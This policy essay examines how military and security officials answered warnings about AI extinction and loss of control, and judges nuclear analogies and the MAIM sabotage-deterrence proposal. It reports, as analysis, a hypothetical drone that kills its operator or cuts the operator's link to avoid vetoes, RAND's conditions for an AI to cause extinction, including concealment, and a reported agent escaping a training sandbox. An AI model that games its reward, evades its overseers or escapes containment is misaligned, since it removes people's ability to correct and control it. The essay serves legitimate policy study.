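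Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and help inspectors verify arms agreements, and a better sensor might spare a future duty officer Petrov's dilemma. He therefore asks for disclosure rather than a general ban. He wants anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to have to say so, and he wants military and intelligence leaders to map where AI could influence a nuclear decision.

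Other governments could not easily check whether a country was doing this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes the difficulty of international verification among five principles for using AI in this field. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell from outside a bunker whether a person or a program wrote the briefing. A leader is also unlikely to find out during an attack. Petrov had reason to doubt the satellite warning because he knew the satellites were new and could see that the radar data did not match. A president who does not know that AI shaped a warning has less reason to question it.

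## Warnings of human extinction and the security world's replies

People who warn that AI could kill everyone have no past incident to cite, unlike officers who fear a false nuclear alarm, of which there have been several. Richard Clarke thought governments handled warnings of unprecedented events especially badly. As White House counter-terrorism chief before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he had pressed his superiors, without much success, to treat al-Qaeda as urgent. In 2017 he and R. P. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council, published *Warnings*, a book about experts who foresaw disasters but failed to persuade anyone. It has a chapter on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had argued for years that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity.

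### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

The two men called such experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include a Boston accountant who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud and a hurricane researcher who said that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm like Katrina. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says they looked for features that distinguish these people from baseless scaremongers. They found 24, which, according to IBM, they reduced to four components. Their Cassandra Coefficient gives a rough rating for each component.

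Yudkowsky told them that once an AI could rewrite itself, it would soon be far smarter than its makers, who could then no longer add safeguards. He said it could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use. He wanted programmers to build in something like ethics from the start. He could not say when the danger would arrive. He said it might be in five years or in sixty, and that anyone who waited to find out would be too late.

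In an article based on the book, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra and left the question open. By their criteria, the answer is mixed.

| Component | Some of the criteria | Yudkowsky in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish; a response is available | The first two fit well, but nobody knew how to program the ethics he wanted |
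| The decision-makers | Nobody in particular is responsible; other business comes first; the remedy offends their ideology | The first two fit, and no official had yet faced a costly remedy |
| The warner | A proven expert; driven by data; questions accepted views; feels personally responsible | The last two fit, but he argued from theory and many AI researchers did not accept him as an expert |
| The critics | They want more proof before they speak; they have careers or money at stake; they say it is too early to act | All three fit some of his critics |

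Clarke judged a warning mainly by who gave it. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert who has studied the data, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. He said such people typically give colleagues their data and ask to be proved wrong. A seismologist can do that with the traces of an ancient tsunami, but Yudkowsky had no data on superintelligence because none existed. He therefore fails Clarke's strictest test, whether or not his argument is sound.

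The other components have a different weakness. A warning that sounds outlandish and describes something unprecedented is likely to be ignored, whether it is true or false. These features are evidence for a warning only if they are more common among true warnings than false ones, and Clarke and Eddy could not measure that because they mostly studied disasters that had happened. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional stock-picker, applies the coefficient to the Madoff case. The reviewer rated the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the method would have led him to give a correct warning fairly low priority.

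The reviewer also found mistakes in the chapter on AI. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, when fewer than half did. They also said Yudkowsky had a plan to restrain AI through checks and balances, which the reviewer thought would work about as well as mice trying to control people by setting some against others.

Clarke's own forecasts show how hard it is to know which warnings to believe. At the same MIT event he said that the sea could rise by six to nine metres by 2050 or 2075, much faster than most climate scientists expected. The sea is now rising by less than a centimetre a year, and would have to rise by about 12 centimetres a year to reach even six metres by 2075. He and Eddy also wrote of numerous covert efforts around the world to build superintelligence. The leading efforts turned out to be run by companies that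 state their goal publicly and need enormous data centres, which makes them easier to regulate than the book suggested.

They proposed a modest remedy, a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for disasters that no other part of government was handling. An official could support that office without believing Yudkowsky's warning.

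### Danzig on losing control

Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, came to a related worry through military planning. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but denied that superiority would make the country safe.

Danzig argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. Once the United States develops a new technology, others usually copy it, often with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. More complicated systems then interact in more ways, and some of those interactions will lead to accidents, sabotage or unintended behaviour. An escaped pathogen or computer virus spreads beyond the country that made it. Danzig therefore expected American progress to increase the danger, and he predicted that on a number of occasions the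 national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

He thought keeping a human in the loop had a small and declining benefit. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems that fail less disastrously. He thought the hardest task was helping opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

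Danzig mostly described failures from which a country might recover, whereas Yudkowsky expected one that nobody would survive. Danzig's warning was also much easier for the Pentagon to accept, since he had run one of its departments and did not ask it to give anything up. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined officials from two government research agencies at the launch of Danzig's report, which CNAS asked Paul Scharre to host.

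His reasoning also complicates the usual argument about rivals, because if China will build a dangerous system whatever the United States does, the United States has reason both to compete and to help Chinese engineers avoid an accident. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. It is close to what Danzig asked for, though there is no sign that his report led to it.

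### The Pentagon and the six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and society losing control of its future, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

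Defence officials rejected a pause almost at once. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore on 3 May that he did not support one. "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?" he asked. His answer was potential adversaries overseas. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reports that he suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible. Three weeks later, he repeated his objection in St. Louis and said a pause risked ceding the lead to China or Russia, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

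Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency responsible for the Pentagon's networks, also called a pause a mistake because adversaries would carry on. But MeriTalk's *DoD Leaders* reports that he thought the technology would help novices write malware more than it would help those adversaries. If so, a six-month pause would have given adversaries less of an advantage than his objection implied.

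Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest reply. He had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, so he could judge the technical claims himself. He said the United States would lose its lead if it went six months without progress. He also said he was "scared to death", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). He feared that people would trust fluent machines too much, and not Skynet, as he described the fears of Musk and of Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, who had just left Google. Martell held that language models only predict the next word and do not reason. That description now looks poor, but his worry about misplaced trust has held up better, and it overlaps with one that AI researchers and officers share about automation in nuclear warning.

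Martell also said that clean data and a dashboard would satisfy most of the Pentagon's requests for AI. A pause on training the largest models would have disrupted little of that work. Sherman's objection was therefore mainly about the national lead in AI, and he may have been right that China would not have joined. Chinese companies continued, as he predicted, but American ones did too, so nobody found out whether six months would have been long enough for China to catch up.

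Senators had heard similar replies in April. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* reports that all three witnesses before an armed services subcommittee said a pause was neither feasible nor militarily advisable. Two were executives at companies that sell software to the armed forces. The third was Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, which does research for the Pentagon.

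Matheny had other ways to slow dangerous projects. The transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records him asking the government to:

- make companies report large training runs and computing clusters, using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War
- control exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them
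- require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who train large models
- pay for research into chips that would block the training of large models without safeguards

The pause letter had also asked governments to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. The pause failed, but part of this request became policy in October 2023, when Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports on the largest training runs, much as Matheny had proposed. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

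On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No senior Pentagon official seems to have answered it directly. The statement proposed no remedy, so officials had nothing to reject and the chief executives could sign it while continuing to train larger models. This helps explain both the long list of signatories and the muted response.

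### Colonel Hamilton's drone

That same week, newspapers reported that an American military AI had turned on its operator in a simulation. The story came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May. Hasnain reposted part of the society's account in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

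In Hamilton's telling, a simulated drone was assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred result. Because the operator's refusals prevented some strikes, it killed the operator. Engineers then deducted points in training for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

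The Air Force denied the account. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said it "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", Task & Purpose reports. In a notice the society added to its website on 2 June, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, he said it was based on plausible scenarios. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that such an outcome was plausible.

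No drone attacked anyone, even in a simulation, but the reasoning is still worth checking because AI researchers had described the same problem in their work on off switches. Suppose a drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids three attacks in ten. A drone that obeys averages seven points per site, while one that removes the operator's veto averages ten. A large penalty for killing the operator removes the incentive to kill, but the drone can still gain the extra three points by cutting the radio link.

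Cutting the link to its operator would help the drone only if it were allowed to fire unless told not to, and most armed drones must receive a "go" first. The drone would also have to discover during training that towers carry orders, which a simple system would be unlikely to do. Hamilton's story is therefore a fair warning about a particular bad design, but it tells us little about the drones the Air Force was flying in 2023.

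Hamilton had used the story to caution against relying too much on AI. As an officer in charge of testing, he could have made AI researchers' concerns credible to other officers, but he presented a hypothetical case as if it were a test result, and his retraction gave sceptics an easy example of a false alarm.

### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

RAND examined the idea of extinction more carefully in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team took three technologies that might end humanity (nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate) and asked what an AI would have to do with each to leave no survivors. They did not estimate a probability. The three exercises were scenario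 analyses in which nobody played the AI, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls them wargames.

Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The nuclear war scenario was consistent with this hypothesis. Even if an AI could fire all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

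The team found disease more worrying, though a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive out of eight billion. Several pathogens released together might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to find the surviving groups, some of them on islands or in isolated settlements. The team thought ordinary warming very unlikely to cause extinction, but an AI that secretly manufactured huge quantities of gases thousands of times more potent than carbon dioxide might make the planet uninhabitable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the team as ranking pandemics ahead of nuclear war and climate change.

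Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to get people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died

They could not rule out that someone would build such a system, perhaps by accident. Their initial hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, although they judged extinction immensely difficult to bring about. Vermeer opposed shutting down AI research over the extinction risk and recommended safety work that would also reduce lesser dangers.

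Yudkowsky would dispute the first requirement. On his account, an AI that covered the land with factories and power stations could exterminate people without aiming to, much as builders destroy an anthill. A superintelligence might also use a method that no one at RAND thought of. This possibility limits any list of scenarios, but it also makes his claim very hard to test, because no list could cover every method.

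The standard of leaving no survivors matters more to a defence ministry. In RAND's analysis, an attack that killed four billion people would count as a failure to cause extinction, even though it would be the worst event in history. A government worried about AI-designed diseases needs to know how likely a very large epidemic is, not whether anyone on a remote island would survive it. The study is a good reply to people who treat extinction as certain, but it gives officials much less reason to relax about loss of control, because an AI could escape human correction or take power from governments without killing everyone.

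### Shanahan and the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had earlier asked for better programming, but he and Soares now wanted an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI, with inspectors watching large collections of advanced chips and governments ready to use force against anyone who cheated.

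Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, endorsed the book despite doubting its thesis that the current course of AI would lead to extinction. He acknowledged that his scepticism "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". A longer version of his comment appears in Marcus's post *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. In it he calls the book valuable whatever one thinks of its central argument, because every transformative technology has brought both promise and peril. He thought its proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

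Other insiders went further, according to MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised Barack Obama on nuclear weapons, said the book made a compelling case that "superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary of homeland security, said the book was worth readers' attention even if they did not agree with its predictions. R. P. Eddy, who in 2017 had left open whether Yudkowsky was a Cassandra, wrote, "I wish this wasn't real", and told readers to demand guardrails.

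Endorsements on a book's cover are weak evidence that its argument is right, because publishers print only the favourable ones. The endorsements from former officials mainly show that they felt able to praise such a book under their own names. MIRI reports that many people still in government, including members of Congress, officials and their staff, declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

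The change in remedy may have helped. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for the security-law site Lawfare, recalls an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and announced a strategy of "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it left officials nothing to do. A treaty with inspectors is at least a kind of proposal familiar to someone like Wolfsthal, though the major powers are unlikely to sign one.

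### Coxon and Michael

Jacob Coxon's warning reached far more people than the book. In September 2026 he left Anthropic and posted on X that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, according to 财联社's *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. The post had more than 150 million views within days. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning.

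Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered on 10 September at a defence industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. "It just goes to fear of data centers, fear of change", he said, and these fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he also thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the possible harms.

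Michael's explanation of why people are afraid does not show that they are wrong. Coxon had helped build the systems he was describing, so fear of data centres is unlikely to explain his resignation. The free market is also an odd remedy to offer Coxon, who blamed the danger on competition between companies. A company that slows down bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit if it prevents a disaster, so competition alone gives it little reason to wait. Cooperation and government oversight could change that, but only if they imposed real limits, and Michael did not propose any in those remarks.

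Earlier in 2026, however, he had said he was concerned that companies were releasing what amounted to "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's model Mythos, and that they had a duty to be careful with them, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. He therefore accepted that AI could be very good at breaking into computers, but he worried about who might use it, whereas Coxon worried that it might act for itself.

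Michael had other reasons to be unfriendly to a warning from an Anthropic engineer. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company over safeguards. At the same conference, he insisted that the armed forces must be able to use AI "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Coxon had also attacked Anthropic, so he was hardly speaking for it, but any limit strict enough to satisfy Coxon would also have limited what Michael could buy.

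Shanahan doubted the extinction thesis too. He had retired and had no programme to protect, so he could more easily admit that he might be mistaken. He was also commenting on a whole book, while Michael was remarking briefly on a post. Even so, Shanahan's position is easier to defend than Michael's. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely but is not certain has good reason to support precautions whose burden is small compared with the possible loss. Supporting them does not require accepting a worldwide halt, which Shanahan did not endorse.

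Coxon at least gave a date by which his warning can be tested. If the decade ends without a disaster, that will be evidence against the belief he reported, though weaker evidence if governments have by then imposed the kind of restraint he wanted.

### An admiral's signature and a committee

Admiral Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, has publicly supported a ban on developing superintelligence. He signed a statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, that calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

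Mullen had held the highest post in the American armed forces, but his signature carries less weight than the retired officers' 1996 letter against landmines, because no officer has experience of superintelligence. The statement's request was easier to accept in one respect, since no service would lose a weapon it already used. But complying would put a country at a disadvantage later if superintelligence proved possible and a rival built it first, and the statement, at one sentence, was too short to explain how governments would detect cheating.

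Congress gave the Pentagon a different task that December, ordering it in the annual defence act to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are to lead the committee, which must study how AI might develop towards artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work. It must also examine what adversaries are building and plan how the department should adopt and govern such systems and limit their risks.

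The committee's report is not due until 31 January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge its work. Its mandate gives the Pentagon a formal reason to study very advanced AI, a subject Martell was content to leave to Musk and Hinton in 2023. But Congress asked how the armed forces should prepare for such systems, not whether anyone should build them. The committee could take loss of control seriously within those terms by working out how commanders would notice that a system was no longer under their control and what they could still do.

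## Nuclear analogies for AI and the experts who judged them

Security professionals had no doctrine for superintelligence, but they had been managing nuclear weapons since 1945, so some technologists began to describe AI in nuclear terms. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspection agency in 2023, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in 2025. Nuclear specialists tested both ideas, and most concluded that the comparison failed.

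### An atomic agency for AI

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would eventually need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use the technology to build them.

An AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their use. Companies would adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and then individual countries would impose them. Projects below the threshold would need no licence.

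Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman had already cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate that month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed an equivalent agency for AI.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Much of a nuclear inspector's work is bookkeeping. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors count the containers, measure some of the contents, and install seals and cameras that would reveal any movement between visits. They then compare the stock with the records:

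missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors also need cameras.

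Inspectors can also look for undeclared work. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, explain that bomb materials have unique signatures, so a routine inspection can expose a secret programme from tiny traces. They consider the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. Inspection still depends on governments letting inspectors in. An article in Lawfare warns anyone designing an AI agency about the difficulties nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Iran, for example, removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022.

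### Why specialists doubted the analogy

Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute and Patricia Lewis, who had directed security research at the London think tank Chatham House, argued that AI is mostly software with uses throughout society, so nobody could contain it the way governments contain plutonium. Michael Horowitz, who had run the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn made a similar case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. They described the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that works only if its members control something nobody else can get.

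Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but they differ from it in several ways, and a trained model differs even more.

| | Bomb-grade uranium or plutonium | Advanced AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, like any other file |
| Who can produce it? | A few countries with special plants | A few companies | Anyone with enough chips, data and skill |
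| What would an inspector detect? | Radiation and tiny traces | Electricity use and heat | Nothing, from outside the computer |
| Civilian value | Limited | Very large | Very large |
| How much is dangerous? | An agreed number of kilograms | No agreed number | No agreed test |

The hardest problem for an agency is that AI and nuclear weapons give countries an advantage in different ways. Horowitz and Kahn pointed out that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allowed that superintelligence might be an exception, but called the concept ambiguous and unproven.

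Stewart (2023) raised a political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He argued that governments must agree on what a threat is, and that it is credible, before they act together, and that nobody had established how AI could destroy the world. The IAEA's history supports him, since the agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do.

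Both pairs of critics instead suggested something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests medicines before companies sell them. Afina and Lewis also wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change, while Horowitz and Kahn pointed to the body that sets standards for civil aviation. These models would suit most AI products, but a regulator that checks products before sale could act too late if a system escapes during development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The incident supports the argument for inspecting laboratories as well as products, though it does not show that AI could destroy humanity.

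### Could inspectors count chips?

OpenAI's leaders had suggested an answer to some of these objections. They thought that tracking computing power and energy "could go a long way", because a very large training run needs equipment that is hard to hide. An inspector could estimate the size of a run with a simple formula:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

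Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A leading chip of that period could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company using 40 per cent of that capacity would need about 32,000 chips to finish a run of that size in 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for the power lines and the heat. They could also check the manufacturers' sales records, because only a few companies make such chips.

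Even if inspectors lost track of only 1 per cent of a million chips, a cheat could use the missing 10,000 to complete the same run in under ten months. Horowitz and Kahn noted that smugglers had already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and expected Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually.

Better training methods would weaken the limit even if every chip stayed where it belonged. If programmers could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, they would need only 3,200 chips and less than five megawatts. The agency would then have to lower its threshold and inspect many more ordinary businesses.

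Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing, because the same chips can serve a shopping website or train a dangerous model. Location reports from the chips would not show this. If companies let inspectors examine their work, counting chips could help enforce a temporary limit on the largest training runs, but it could not locate copies of a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

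OpenAI's leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They did not explain how much less surveillance their own threshold would need.

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They favoured perplexity as a common measure of capability, because it reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity would detect progress that a count of chips misses, but an inspector would need access to the model and a test text that was not in its training data. The score also doesn't show whether a model will obey people. Constantin reports that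 Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war in its 2023 statement. Schmidt had chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and Wang ran Scale AI, which worked for the armed forces. They wanted the United States to compete with China in AI and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and their most disputed idea was about deterrence.

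They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other could still retaliate. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate the rest. It might even invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close.
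3. Rivals would be in danger whether the leading country controlled its AI or lost control of it, and they could not rely on its promises.
4. They could stop the project. Advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security. Rivals could secretly spoil a training run, then use more destructive cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
5. They would rather risk a conflict than accept domination.
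6. The leading country, expecting sabotage, would hold back or negotiate.

The wording of the threat changed soon after publication. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* reproduces an early summary, which said that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. A version from April 2025 said instead that they may threaten to do so. The second wording fits deterrence better, because deterrence succeeds when the threat does not have to be carried out.

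Computer scientists have useful expertise on the second premise and part of the fourth. The others are mostly about how governments behave, which deterrence scholars study. Three such scholars at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon published a critique.

### Would the threat work?

The RAND analysts doubted that sabotage would deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it attacked. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and sabotage would stop its programme nine times in ten. Racing is then worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the government races. If each successful attack also did damage worth 20, racing would be worth minus 8 on average, and the government would give up.

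Some of that extra damage would come from wrecked data centres, which a government could keep for other work if it stopped voluntarily. The RAND comparison therefore overstates how similar the two losses are. But the rest of the extra damage would probably have to come from the danger of a wider war. A safer way to change the calculation is to offer a rival something for stopping, such as a treaty that binds both sides.

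In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied that the threat is useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose slower methods that alarmed others less. They also argued that rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if someone could detect and punish cheating. This is a reasonable defence of having some leverage, but it describes something much less stable than nuclear deterrence.

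In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubted that either country could carry out the threat, because neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney added in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an attacker would risk nuclear retaliation, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might consider American domination less dangerous than such retaliation.

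The early nuclear age is a poor precedent for the fifth premise. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it built a bomb, but their government did not attack, and Soviet leaders responded to the monopoly by stealing designs and building their own bomb. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise think that China might steal an American model instead of attacking a data centre. A defender of the strategy replied that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the countries.

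### Red lines and false alarms

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney asked at which step China should act. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a huge number of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also argued that a red line can be vague. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down the grid.

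But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas automated research takes place inside a company's computers. A laboratory might automate half of its research one year and 75% the next, with a few people still approving the results. Foreign spies would struggle to tell when it had crossed the line.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that the deterrence strategy relies heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a capable model built relatively cheaply. Arnold also worried that dozens of scattered sites would be hard to watch, that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that spying on a rival's progress could look like an attempt to steal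 it.

American analysts could make two kinds of mistake, and either could be disastrous. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and recommend an attack, or they might miss a real breakthrough. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would have a reason to strike first because it knew the other feared being too late.

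Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thought it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race dangerous, with or without their strategy. They are right that governments would spy on and fear each other anyway. But a policy of sabotage would require officials to prepare attacks and decide what should trigger them, so a false alarm would be more likely to end in violence.

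Mazarr's deepest objection is that the strategy reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers were relatively safe because a first strike could not protect the attacker from retaliation, whereas under MAIM a first strike is supposed to work. The strategy therefore requires countries not to protect their AI projects too well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if countries did protect them that well, rivals might have no threat left except missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

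Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that their idea relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compared it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. That example is not reassuring. A computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

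### Resilience instead

Mazarr suggested that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence gathering, stay close to the other's level of AI and prepare its society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. Mueller, another of the RAND critics, pursued a related idea with Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

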